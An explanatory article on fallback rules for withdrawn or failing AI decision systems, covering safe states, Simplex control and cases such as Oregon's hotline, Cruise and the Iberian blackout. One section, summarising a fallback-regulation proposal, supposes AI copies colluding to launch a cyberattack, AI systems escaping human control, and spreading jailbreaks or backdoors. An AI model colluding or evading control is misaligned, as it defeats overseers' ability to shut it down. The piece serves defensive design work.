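# Human-written fallback rules for when an AI decision system fails or is withdrawn

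## What it means to take an AI out of a decision

Organisations increasingly let AI systems sort, rank, approve and control. A hospital may use one to order its waiting list, a bank to pick out suspicious payments, and a child-protection agency to decide which reports to investigate. Such a system can break down, lose the trust of the people who rely on it, or have to be withdrawn because of a law or contract, but the patients, payments and reports keep arriving. A fallback rule is an instruction that people write in advance for that situation. Designing one draws on control engineering, aviation, nuclear power and hospital practice, and on research into how well simple decision rules perform.

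Oregon's child-abuse hotline stopped using a predictive model in 2022. Screeners at the hotline decide whether to assign each report for investigation or close it. In December 2018, the state began giving some screeners the model to help with that choice, starting with 11 people, according to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief*. The model used child-welfare records to calculate a family's risk. On 19 May 2022, the agency's deputy director, Lacey Andresen, emailed staff that hotline workers would stop using the model at the end of June, according to Techdirt's *Oregon State Officials Dump AI Tool Used To Initiate Child Welfare Investigations*. Screeners then needed to know how to handle calls without it.

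Oregon's Department of Human Services had already decided in 2021 to replace its screening process. A less automated procedure called Structured Decision Making was to take over on 30 June, according to Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022). PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* noted that many other child-welfare agencies already worked in a similar way. The old score could not be carried over. A department official named Sunderland explained that it rested on aggregate data, while the new procedure uses information about the particular family. Screeners had six weeks' notice that they would make the same decision by a different procedure. Many organisations would have less notice, and some would have no alternative procedure.

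### The basic terms

The *AI decision layer* is the part of a process in which an AI system makes, ranks or filters decisions that people or machines then act on. In Oregon, the layer only produced a score that a screener could take into account. In a bank, it can handle much more of the process. Galletti and Goldman's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?* describes AI systems that filter, score and prioritise large volumes of activity before any member of staff sees it, in banks that have cut back the older manual routes. If that layer is removed, staff lose the sorting they used to decide where to look.

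A *fallback rule* is an instruction, prepared in advance, for what to do when the AI decision layer is not in use. It is *local* if people can apply it with the information, tools and authority they have on the spot. It is *legible* if the people who must apply it can read and check it without help from the AI it replaces. A rule can have one property and lack the other. "Investigate if the central register shows two earlier reports" is legible, but it is not local for a screener who cannot open the register. A printed card with sixty weighted factors is local, but it is not legible if hardly anyone who uses it can tell whether the weights are sensible.

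Stock control offers a rule with both properties. Under a base-stock policy a warehouse picks a target level, S, and at each review orders enough to get back to it:

order = S − (stock on hand + stock already ordered − stock owed to customers)

A warehouse can decide how much to order by subtracting its inventory position from a target. The position is the stock on the shelf plus the stock on the way, minus the units owed. With a target of 400, 150 units on the shelf, 100 on the way and 20 owed, the position is 230 and the order is 170. If the result is negative, the warehouse orders nothing. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of policy as the fallback for an AI system that manages inventory. A storekeeper can do the calculation by hand and check the subtraction, but not necessarily the reasoning behind the choice of 400.

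### Outage, loss of trust, withdrawal

In an outage, the AI stops working because a server fails or the supplier's service no longer responds. Galletti and Goldman list the likely effects in a bank: fraud checks stall, monitoring for money laundering misses activity it would normally flag, and loan approvals freeze. An outage is fairly easy to notice, and it gives staff no reason to doubt what the AI produced beforehand, so they can keep working down that morning's ranked list until it is out of date. The fallback mainly has to start quickly and handle the queue.

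Loss of trust is harder. The AI still runs, but people have reason to think it is wrong because of a bug, an intruder, or drift, which means that conditions no longer match the model's training data. Bank compliance teams sometimes suspend a working system because they doubt its output. Somebody has to decide to do this, since the screen may look much as it did the day before. The AI's earlier outputs are also suspect, so staff can no longer safely work from the morning's list, and a fallback that uses any of the AI's scores may repeat its errors.

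Switching off an AI system also leaves its earlier decisions in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, because other people and systems may already have acted on the component's outputs. A hospital that shuts down a faulty triage model still has to find the patients the model has already sent home. The fallback for this kind of removal therefore needs a second instruction specifying which past decisions to reopen.

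Withdrawal means removing a working system because of a choice, a law or a contract. On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed US federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, after a dispute over military uses. Most agencies had to stop at once, while the Pentagon got six months to phase out the technology already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*. The State Department asked employees with custom set-ups running on Claude to move to another supplier's model by 6 March, one week after the order, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026).

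When a working AI system is withdrawn, its old outputs may still be good, but the system may never come back. The fallback then becomes the ordinary way of working, and a rule that is tolerable for an afternoon may be too crude or unfair to use for a year. A withdrawal can also rule out switching to an older version of the same model. An older Claude model would not have helped the State Department, because the order covered the supplier rather than a particular version.

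Real cases do not always fit a single category. In an email to Oregon staff, Andresen tied the change to reducing disparities in which families the state investigates. Sunderland told Willamette Week that the department dropped the tool because it did not fit the new procedure, not because its results were racially biased. The reason matters because if the score was biased, someone ought to look again at the families it affected, whereas if it was merely incompatible, the screeners only needed the new procedure.

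### What can take the AI's place

Suppose a bank has to stop using a model that scores every outgoing payment for fraud. The bank has roughly six options.

| Replacement | What the bank does | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Releases no payments until the model returns | Wages and rents go unpaid |
| Hold the last decision | Keeps cleared payees cleared and blocked payees blocked | Gives no answer for a new payee, and preserves old errors |
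| Fixed plan | Releases payments in a preset order, payroll first | Takes no account of what is happening that day |
| Simple rule | Delays any payment above a set sum to a payee the customer has never paid before | Misses small frauds, and fraudsters can learn the threshold |
| Hand over to people | Has analysts judge each payment | Too few analysts, or analysts out of practice |
| Weaker AI | Scores payments with an older or smaller model | May share the fault that removed the first one |

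Stopping an AI system gets the most attention in law. The European Union's AI Act calls for people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, where it can remain without causing unacceptable harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes this wording alongside a principle from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm. Neither passage settles what should happen after the halt, such as how a bank should treat the next payment. For many services, the halt itself is harmful.

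A system can also combine these options. Dai and colleagues describe one that first narrows the AI's range of actions, then reverts to a conservative policy, and finally requires a person's approval before it commits to anything. In their inventory example, the system switches to the base-stock rule when warning signs appear, and a person with authority assigned in advance steps in if the signs persist. They call fallback "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response". Handing over to people is therefore an incomplete plan unless someone has decided which people will take over, what information they will have and what rule they will follow.

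### The proposal to require a fallback by regulation

In *Idea: Safe Fallback Regulations for Widely Deployed AI Systems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Aaron Scher (2024) argued that regulators should require AI providers to prepare for the removal of their systems. If AI systems come to control medication doses, food supply chains and power plants, Scher reasoned, shutting them down could lead to the loss of millions of dollars or human lives, yet in some emergencies leaving them on would be worse. Scher also argued that the market gives developers too little reason to prepare, because they keep most of the profit from normal operation while society bears most of the harm from a catastrophe. Scher would have developers pay in advance to build and test fallback systems, much as hospitals must have backup power.

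*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had already warned that reliance on AI could make shutting it down disruptive or even impossible, and that people invested in a system might resist. In *Deployment Corrections*, a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) listed harm to the company and coordination problems among the disincentives to correcting a model already in use. Scher adds that a tested fallback reduces what is lost by switching a system off, which makes it more likely that somebody will do it in time.

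In Scher's scheme, four kinds of threat might trigger the fallback: AI systems that coordinate to escape human control; a jailbreak (an input that defeats a model's safeguards) or a hidden backdoor that spreads widely; an ordinary bug that badly degrades one model; and malicious use too diffuse to block user by user. In the main example, a company uses GPT-5, which did not yet exist, through OpenAI's servers to watch for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch one. It notifies the customers who use the model for cyberdefence and immediately routes their requests to the older GPT-4, reformatting their prompts to suit it. OpenAI also makes its jailbreak detection more sensitive, and the company has on-call security experts watch alongside GPT-4. GPT-5 returns to use once engineers have understood and fixed the problem. Everyone involved has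 agreed on and tested these steps beforehand.

Scher offered all this tentatively, after about 15 hours of thought, and left open the central design question of what to fall back to, which is obvious for a hospital's power supply but not for AI. Scher suggested weaker, trustworthy models only as an initial answer, with narrow AI systems and non-AI methods as possible improvements. Scher also asked how far back a provider would have to go. If several generations of models are under suspicion, the most recent one people still trust may not be good enough for the job. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, cites the proposal under the open question of how to stop cascading failures in AI systems.

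### A weaker model or a written rule

The argument for a weaker model starts with the volume of transactions. Galletti and Goldman report that HSBC uses AI to analyse hundreds of millions of transactions a month for signs of financial crime. If we take a low figure of 100 million and assume that one transaction in a thousand needs a person's attention, there would be 100,000 cases a month. An analyst who clears 40 a day over 20 working days gets through 800, so the bank would need 125 analysts, and it would still need something to pick out those cases.

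High volume alone, however, is only an argument against relying on unaided people. A computer can apply a written rule to 100 million payments at least as easily as it can run a model on them. The weaker model has an advantage over a written rule when the input is free text, camera footage or network traffic and nobody can describe in a few sentences what to look for. That is true of Scher's cyberdefence example, but mostly not of payment limits and stock orders.

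Continuity is the other attraction, as the State Department's switch shows on a small scale. The department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, according to Defense One (2026). Employees kept a working chatbot, but the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. That gap does little harm in a general office assistant, where users can look up recent events elsewhere. It would be more serious in a system that screens people against current sanctions lists, and the interface would look the same to the user.

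The most obvious advantage of written rules is that people can read and understand them. A ward manager or a fraud analyst can read a rule months before anyone needs it, object to it, and notice when it gives a silly answer in a particular case. To learn how a fallback model behaves, they would have to test it at length, and they would still be guessing about cases they had not tried.

Fallbacks also differ in how separate they are from the AI that failed. Dai and colleagues call "AI checks AI" a weak safeguard in hospital operations, because a second model often shares the first one's data and blind spots. They are writing about supervision, but the same reason applies when a second model replaces the first. Scher raises the same worry by asking whether a jailbreak that works on the strong model would also work on the weak one. In the GPT-5 example, both models also run at OpenAI, so an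 outage there or an order against the company would remove both. A jailbreak cannot alter a rule on a printed card, but the card can still be wrong, and if an AI helped to draft it, its independence needs checking too.

Neither work tests a weaker model against a written rule on the same task, so the choice between them rests on argument for now. It depends largely on why the AI was removed. When one supplier's service is down or a contract has ended, a model from another supplier is a reasonable stand-in, because nothing suggests that it shares a defect. When people have stopped trusting the AI but do not yet know what is wrong with it, they cannot tell whether the older model has the same fault, so a written rule is most useful then. An organisation can also prepare both. Scher's imaginary company could have GPT-4 monitor the network and, in case GPT-4 also comes under suspicion, keep a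 short written instruction to refuse all new outside connections and telephone the engineer on call.

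## Choosing a safe state for each decision

A rule that refuses all new outside connections suits a company that can manage without them for an evening, but it could delay treatment in a hospital that receives laboratory results over the same network. Before writing any rules, designers therefore need to know which decisions the AI makes and what happens if nobody makes them.

### Listing the decisions

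An AI system usually makes several decisions. A bank's fraud model, for example, decides which payments to release and which to hold. It also ranks the held payments for analysts, which in practice determines which ones go unreviewed that day. Each decision needs its own entry in an inventory, because a replacement that works for one may fail for another.

For each line, the designer records the harm of a wrong decision, the harm of making no decision, and how long the decision can wait. A first draft might look like this, but the real entries should come from the people who deal with the consequences.

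| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Harm if nobody decides | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a first payment to a new payee | The customer loses the money, often for good | A bill or house purchase is late | Hours |
| Release a company's payroll | A large fraud, though a rare one | Employees cannot pay their rent | Until the end of payday |
| Reorder a stock item | Surplus or shortage | The shelf empties | Days |
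| Rank a hospital waiting list | An urgent patient waits too long | Patients keep yesterday's order | A few days, except for new urgent cases |
| Investigate or close a child-abuse report | A child stays in danger, or a family faces a needless inquiry | The same as closing the report | Minutes to a day |
| Give one road the green light | A collision | Drivers improvise | Seconds |

Making no decision usually has the same effect as making a particular one. If nobody screens a report to a child-abuse hotline, the child is no better off than if a screener had closed the report.

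The designer can often calculate how long a decision can wait. Suppose a warehouse has 150 units in stock and none on the way, sells 25 a day, and receives deliveries four days after ordering. The stock will run out in six days, so the order can wait two days.

The longer a bank holds a payment, the more the delay costs. Suppose one in 1,000 unscored payments is fraudulent and the average fraud costs £3,000. Releasing an unscored payment therefore costs £3 on average. If holding it costs the payer and recipient a combined 50p an hour in fees and inconvenience, holding is cheaper for the first six hours and more expensive after that. These figures are invented, but a bank could estimate its own, separately for payroll and for first payments to strangers. An average is a poor guide when one error could kill someone, so the inventory should also record the worst case for those decisions.

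Dai and colleagues describe a delegated decision along six dimensions, some of which would make useful extra columns in the inventory. One is commitment authority, or whether the AI can bind the organisation or only recommend. Another is temporal state coupling, or how much today's decision limits tomorrow's options. For example, a wrong stock order is still in the warehouse next month, but a badly timed green light is over in a minute. They would also give an AI more autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal, an action specified in advance and a named person to escalate to. If the inventory lists no action or no person for a decision, the organisation does not yet have a fallback for it.

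### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A safe state is one in which a system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. It must also be safe to reach and tolerable for as long as the repair takes. For example, a lift stopped between floors is safe for its passengers for half an hour, but not for a weekend.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if its failures lead to the safe state. One common design is *de-energise-to-trip*. For example, an electric current holds a fuel valve open against a spring, and when the safety system cuts the current, the spring closes the valve. The valve also closes if the power fails or somebody cuts the cable, so most faults in the safety system stop the fuel too. The drawback is false trips, since a loose wire can shut down a healthy plant.

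Sometimes a false trip is dangerous, as with equipment that floods a room with fire-suppressing gas. Engineers often design such equipment to activate only when it receives a current instead. They have to monitor the wiring and provide backup power, because a broken wire would otherwise disable the protection without anyone noticing.

The same choice arises when an organisation connects an AI to a process. If payments need the AI's approval, a crash holds up every payment. If they go out unless the AI objects, a crash lets every fraudulent payment through, and customers notice nothing unusual. Whoever builds the connection makes this choice, perhaps without having thought about it.

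An aircraft in flight can't stop safely in the way that a valve can be closed. Its flight controls have to be *fail-operational*, meaning they keep working after a fault, usually because another channel takes over. This costs more because the designer has to supply a second way to do the job. The inventory helps to show which decisions justify the expense, namely those where going without a decision would cause harm before anyone could repair the AI.

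### Keeping protection separate from control

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. In these plants, an ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. A *safety instrumented system*, normally with its own sensors, logic and valves, backs it up. It acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, and then brings the process to its safe state.

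The safety system is there to catch faults in ordinary control, among other things, so the two should not depend on the same parts. Suppose both rely on one level gauge in a tank, and the gauge sticks. The controller keeps filling the tank, and the safety system does not trip because the reading never rises.

AI can be added without disturbing this separation. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR used a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error, to run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The plant's safety systems stayed in place underneath. A bank or hospital that adopts AI often has no equivalent layer and has to build one.

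Process engineers apply four tests before they count something as a layer of protection. It must be *specific*, meaning it can prevent the particular harm. It must be *independent* of the event that started the problem and of the other layers. It must be *dependable*, with a known and acceptably low chance of failing when needed. It must also be *auditable*, so that someone can test it and check the records.

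The bank's simple rule of delaying large payments to new payees is specific to large first-time frauds, and it does nothing about a criminal who changes the account details of an existing payee. The rule isn't independent of the AI if the bank identifies new payees through the AI's data feed, because one fault can then disable both the AI and the rule. The bank can estimate the rule's dependability by applying it to last year's known frauds, and can audit it by logging every payment it delays.

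How often harm gets through depends heavily on whether the layers of protection fail independently. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error once a year, and each of two layers behind it fails one time in ten. If the layers fail independently, harm gets through about once in 100 years. If a fifth of the first layer's failures also disable the second, harm gets through at least once in 50 years. Human checking adds only modest protection in such calculations, because process-safety engineers commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm at least one time in ten, even with enough time to act.

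### Traffic signals

Many cities use computers to adjust traffic signal timings to the traffic their sensors detect. If this adaptive control fails, there are several simpler ways to run a junction. For example, if the detectors or the link to the control centre fail, the roadside controller can run a fixed timing plan stored in its own memory and selected by time of day. This requires power and a clock, but no information about the traffic.

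If the controller malfunctions, for instance by giving conflicting streams of traffic a green light, a separate monitor in the roadside cabinet switches the signals to flashing. When the signals flash red on every approach, every driver must stop before going on. If the power fails, drivers in California and many other places must treat the dark signal as an all-way stop, where the first to arrive goes first.

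The all-way-stop rule needs no working equipment, but drivers must have learned it beforehand. The convention also differs between countries. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to treat a junction with failed lights as unmarked and to proceed with great care.

Each step down in signal control moves fewer cars. A fixed plan gives green time to empty roads, and an all-way stop makes every vehicle halt. At a single junction the delay is worth accepting, because a queue does less harm than a collision. When signals go dark across a whole district, the queue from one junction can block the next, which makes the safe state harder to sustain.

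### Generator droop

Power stations follow an even simpler local rule. The generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and they slow down when demand exceeds supply. The frequency therefore indicates the balance of the whole grid, and any power station can measure it on the spot. Under *droop control*, each generator adjusts its output according to that one reading:

change in output ÷ rated output = −(change in frequency ÷ normal frequency) ÷ droop

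On a 50 Hz grid, suppose a generator has a droop setting of 5% and the frequency falls by 0.1 Hz, which is 0.2% of normal. Dividing 0.2% by 5% gives 4%, so the generator raises its output by 4% of its rated power. A 500 MW unit adds 20 MW without a message from a control centre.

The rule also divides the extra output among the generators. Suppose a grid loses 1,000 MW, and the generators able to respond have a combined rating of 25,000 MW, so together they have to add 4% of that rating. If they all have 5% droop, the frequency settles about 0.1 Hz low, and each contributes in proportion to its size. A rule to keep raising output until the frequency is exactly 50 Hz would work less well, because no two meters agree perfectly and one station could be increasing its output while another was cutting back.

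Droop stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly low, and slower central control then brings it back to normal. The rule also needs generators to have spare capacity, which grid operators must arrange in advance. Like the storekeeper's base-stock rule, droop depends on its readings still meaning what the designer assumed.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had given its cars two possible safe states after a collision, pulling over out of traffic or staying where they were. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but hit her before stopping. The software then selected pulling over, and the car dragged her forward.

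According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the software's choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes and found that the car had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). She then dropped out of view of its laser sensor. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the car travelled those 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. The software had also failed to detect that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so moving had little benefit.

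Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but the choice of safe state relied on the car's interpretation of a crash at a moment when its sensors might have lost track of the person involved. A car that wrongly stays put blocks a lane, and another vehicle might hit it, but this is much less serious than moving when someone may be underneath. It is therefore better for the car to stay still unless it can rule out a trapped person.

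Cruise changed the software so that a car would remain stationary in the same circumstances. After about three weeks of searching driving records and running simulations, the company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would probably not have exposed a fault that causes collisions so rarely. A designer is more likely to find such a fault by asking what the fallback would do if the information used to select it were wrong.

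### Waymo cars at dark signals

Staying still can also be the wrong choice, particularly when many vehicles do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat traffic lights that are out as four-way stops, as human drivers should. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the cars nevertheless stopped in the road or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked junctions.

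Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a Waymo car at a dark traffic signal may ask for confirmation before it proceeds. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. In this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. As the outage continued and city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park. It then returned them to their depots in waves.

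The four-way-stop rule was local in theory, but some cars needed an answer from elsewhere before applying it. Cars normally run into difficulty at different times, so a small team can support a large fleet. A power cut causes the same difficulty for all of them at once. If a team can answer 60 requests an hour and 90 arrive each hour, 60 cars will be waiting after two hours, and the next car to send a request will wait an hour. The inventory should therefore record how many cases could need the fallback at once.

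Waymo has an interest in how people see the episode, and it reported the 7,000 successful crossings but not the number of cars that stalled. It attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals. But its remedy addresses the weakness it described. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. One notice to the whole fleet could replace many separate requests, although the cars would still need to receive it or be able to manage without it.

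### Load shedding in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's largest blackout since 2003. AI played no part in it, but the blackout is relevant because an automatic fallback worked as its designers intended in an emergency they had not designed it for.

That fallback was load shedding, in which automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers when the frequency drops below set thresholds. As with droop, the reasoning is that low frequency means demand exceeds supply, so reducing demand should restore the balance.

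The underlying problem that day was excessive voltage. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that a lightly loaded transmission line tends to raise the voltage around it, while a heavily loaded one tends to lower it. When a power plant disconnects, the lines that carried its output become less loaded and the voltage rises. Many of the Spanish wind and solar plants had also been helping to hold the voltage down until they disconnected. The higher voltage then caused more plants to disconnect.

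Disconnecting is a safe state for a single plant because it protects the equipment from damage, but each disconnection from the grid made the next more likely. Some plants had set their protection to disconnect them at voltages the rules required them to withstand. An audit of those settings could have revealed this before the emergency.

The frequency fell only after the cascade had begun, and load shedding then started at about 12:33:19. Disconnecting customers reduced the load on the lines further and removed equipment that had been absorbing some of the excess. A Spanish government committee found that load shedding had operated as designed and had probably made the overvoltage worse. At 12:33:23, after the frequency had passed the last threshold for shedding, voltages were still more than 20% above normal. However, Bialek points out that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented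 the blackout.

Other safeguards had unwanted effects too. In the half hour before the blackout, the grid operator responded to two periods of oscillation with steps that included reconnecting lines and reducing exports. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, concluded that these measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, which stayed within operating limits. The operator had also switched a direct-current link with France to a constant flow. This held the last decision in place, which became harmful once Spain was short of power. According to the Spanish committee, Spain was at one point drawing 4,609 MW from France over the ordinary lines while the link was still sending 802 MW back.

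Spain could have lowered the voltage with its shunt reactors, which are large coils, but operators had to connect them manually. At 12:32, Spain was using about 58% of the reactors' capacity, and operators did not have time to connect the rest. According to Bialek, about half of the shunt reactors in France can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly. An inventory would have listed this decision with a waiting time of seconds, which is too short for a manual procedure.

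ENTSO-E's panel recommended modernising the emergency plans to deal with fast changes in voltage. More generally, a designer should write down the condition that each fallback assumes. For load shedding, the note would be "use when demand exceeds supply", followed by the measurements that would indicate a different problem. Someone could then check whether another kind of emergency might produce the same low frequency.

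### Decisions with no safe state

Some decisions have no harmless default, though the designer can still reduce the harm. At a child-abuse hotline, closing a report can leave a child in danger, an unnecessary investigation can hurt a family, and waiting has much the same effect as closing the report. A hospital with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it also has no harmless option.

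One way to choose a safe state is to separate the urgent part of the decision from the rest. A hotline might send someone the same day whenever a caller describes a child in immediate danger, and leave the other reports for an experienced screener in the morning. The rule for urgent cases can be crude because it covers few reports and applies only briefly. It will still miss a child whose caller does not recognise the danger, so the morning review has to cover every report the rule set aside.

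Another approach is to favour the mistake that people can undo. A bank can release a delayed payment later, but it may never recover a stolen one. This argument is weaker for the hotline, because neither a missed injury nor a frightening investigation is easy to reverse. It also fails when the reversible option uses up a scarce resource. If screeners sent every doubtful report for investigation, the investigators would soon have no time for the serious ones.

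Designers can also set aside reserves in advance to allow more time to respond to a failure. A larger stock of an essential medicine lets a hospital go longer without an ordering system, and spare generating capacity leaves room for droop control to raise output. A patient on a ventilator cannot wait at all, so hospitals keep a hand-operated breathing bag within reach. The bag can keep the patient breathing, but it occupies a member of staff for as long as the failure lasts.

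When there is not enough for everyone, the organisation can decide in advance who goes without. Electricity grid operators do this when they plan load shedding. On the day of the blackout in Portugal, pumping stations were disconnected first, followed by consumers who had agreed to interruptions, according to the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC (2025). If the order of priority is written down, the people affected can dispute it beforehand and whoever is on duty does not have to invent one in an emergency, though the loss can still cause harm.

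If none of this reduces the harm to an acceptable level, the organisation has a reason not to depend on the AI for that decision. It could keep the AI in an advisory role, or have people keep handling a substantial share of the cases. Both options give up some of the savings that made the AI attractive. Managers can use the inventory to compare those lost savings with the harm of having no fallback while they can still choose how much to delegate.

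## When the fallback takes over

An organisation that hands a decision to an AI also has to choose a trigger, the observable event or order that puts the fallback rule in force. Even a good rule cannot prevent the harm if the trigger comes too late. If it goes off too often, the organisation loses the benefit of the AI and staff learn to ignore the alarm. Control engineers have a well-studied design for this problem, called Simplex.

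### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described Simplex in a 2001 paper. An *advanced controller* normally runs the machine. It performs well but is too complex for anyone to prove safe. The backup is a simpler, less efficient *baseline controller* that engineers have checked thoroughly. Each time the advanced controller proposes a command, a *decision module* calculates where that command would take the machine. If the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over.

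*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The system gives the list to the fast program, prevents it from adding or changing any items, and starts a timer. When the program returns the list, the system can check the order in one pass. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person does the first sort in place of the fast program.

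Controlling a machine is harder, because there may be no quick way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's decision module instead checks for stability, which is easier. It rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and accepts all others. Sha's real-world example was the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight-control software and a second controller based on the older 747's. During normal operation, the sophisticated software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second controller can handle.

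### Switching before the limit

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, illustrate the timing with a small rover whose baseline controller simply brakes as hard as it can:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × maximum deceleration)

At 4 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the rover needs 4 metres to stop. If it is 3 metres from a wall, it has not yet broken any safety limit, but it can no longer brake in time. The *recovery region* is the set of states from which the baseline controller can still keep the machine safe. For the rover, this is every combination of speed and position in which the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

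The switch has to happen at the edge of the recovery region, which moves farther from the wall as the rover speeds up. The rover needs 4 metres to stop when travelling at 4 metres per second, and 16 metres at 8 metres per second. The decision module must also allow for the time until its next check. If it checks every half second, a rover travelling at 4 metres per second covers 2 metres between checks, so it should start braking 6 metres from the wall.

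Engineers usually have to estimate where the region ends. If they draw it too large, the switch comes too late. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that drawing it too small makes the baseline take over unnecessarily, which hurts performance. They reduced this loss on a path-following robot by calculating regions in advance for different conditions and looking up the relevant one as the robot moved. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average.

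Organisations have recovery regions too, and staff time often sets the boundary. Suppose a bank must clear all held payments by 5 p.m. so that wages arrive, but its AI is slowing down and a queue is forming. Under the fallback rule, 200 payments an hour need checking. Analysts can check 300 an hour, but they need an hour to get into place. If the bank switches at noon, the queue grows by 200 in the first hour, then shrinks by 100 an hour for the remaining four. The analysts will finish on time only if the queue at noon was no longer than 200. If the bank switches after 2 p.m., it will miss the deadline even if the queue is empty at that point, so a trigger set to go off when the first wages are late would come too late to help.

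A bank can calculate this because it can count payments and analysts. According to Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, named after Sha's paper, some chemical plants have no precise mathematical model, and engineers may have to find the recovery region by experiment. A hospital or a child-abuse hotline is in much the same position as these plants, and can run the fallback on a quiet day to find out how long a queue its staff can handle.

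### Why the backup should be simple

Sha also made a general argument for spending money on a simple backup. It starts from three postulates. Complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are the hardest to remove, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits the first two is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability that a program works without failure for a time t, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it, and k is a constant. Doubling the complexity does as much damage as halving the effort. The finite budget means that anyone who builds several versions has to divide the effort among them. With k and t both set to 1 and a total effort of 1, the results are:

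| Design | Calculation | R |
|---|---|---|
| One complex version (C = 1) | e^(−1) | 0.37 |
| Three complex versions with a third of the effort each, deciding by majority | Each has r = e^(−3) = 0.05, so R = 3r² − 2r³ | 0.007 |
| One complex and one simple version (C = 0.1) with half the effort each | 1 − (1 − e^(−2)) × (1 − e^(−0.2)) | 0.84 |

Splitting the budget equally among three teams produces three bad programs, and a majority vote among them is less reliable than one mediocre program. The pair does well because the simple version is so easy to get right that half the budget gives it a reliability of 0.82.

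The simple version would score 0.90 if it received the whole budget, compared with 0.84 for the pair. The complex version is therefore included for its performance rather than its reliability. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides, gives power steering as an example. The motor makes the wheel easy to turn, and the mechanical linkage keeps the car steerable if the power fails. The 0.84 score would count the steering as a success even when only the linkage was working.

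These figures assume that the versions fail independently and that a perfect acceptance test decides which output to use. Sha acknowledged that both are hard to achieve in practice. If the test catches only a fifth of the complex version's errors, the pair's score drops from 0.84 to 0.28, which is worse than the complex version alone. The test has to catch about a third of them for the pair to match the complex version's score. Faults that the two versions share would also lower the pair's score. Sha chose the formula to illustrate the postulates and did not derive it from measurements, so it gives a reason to keep the backup simple but is not suitable for predicting how often a particular backup will work.

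### A backup that nobody has verified

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that the baseline controller does not have to be simple, or even correct. In their design, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the baseline controller proposes a whole plan that begins with that command and ends in a safe state, such as a car parked at the roadside. The decision module simulates the plan and, if it is safe, stores it and carries out the first step. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it stored.

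The machine provably always has a safe plan, because it starts with one and the module only replaces it with another safe plan. In a simulation, this method kept 15 F-16 aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart as they crossed a circle, even though the plans came from neural networks and were sometimes wrong.

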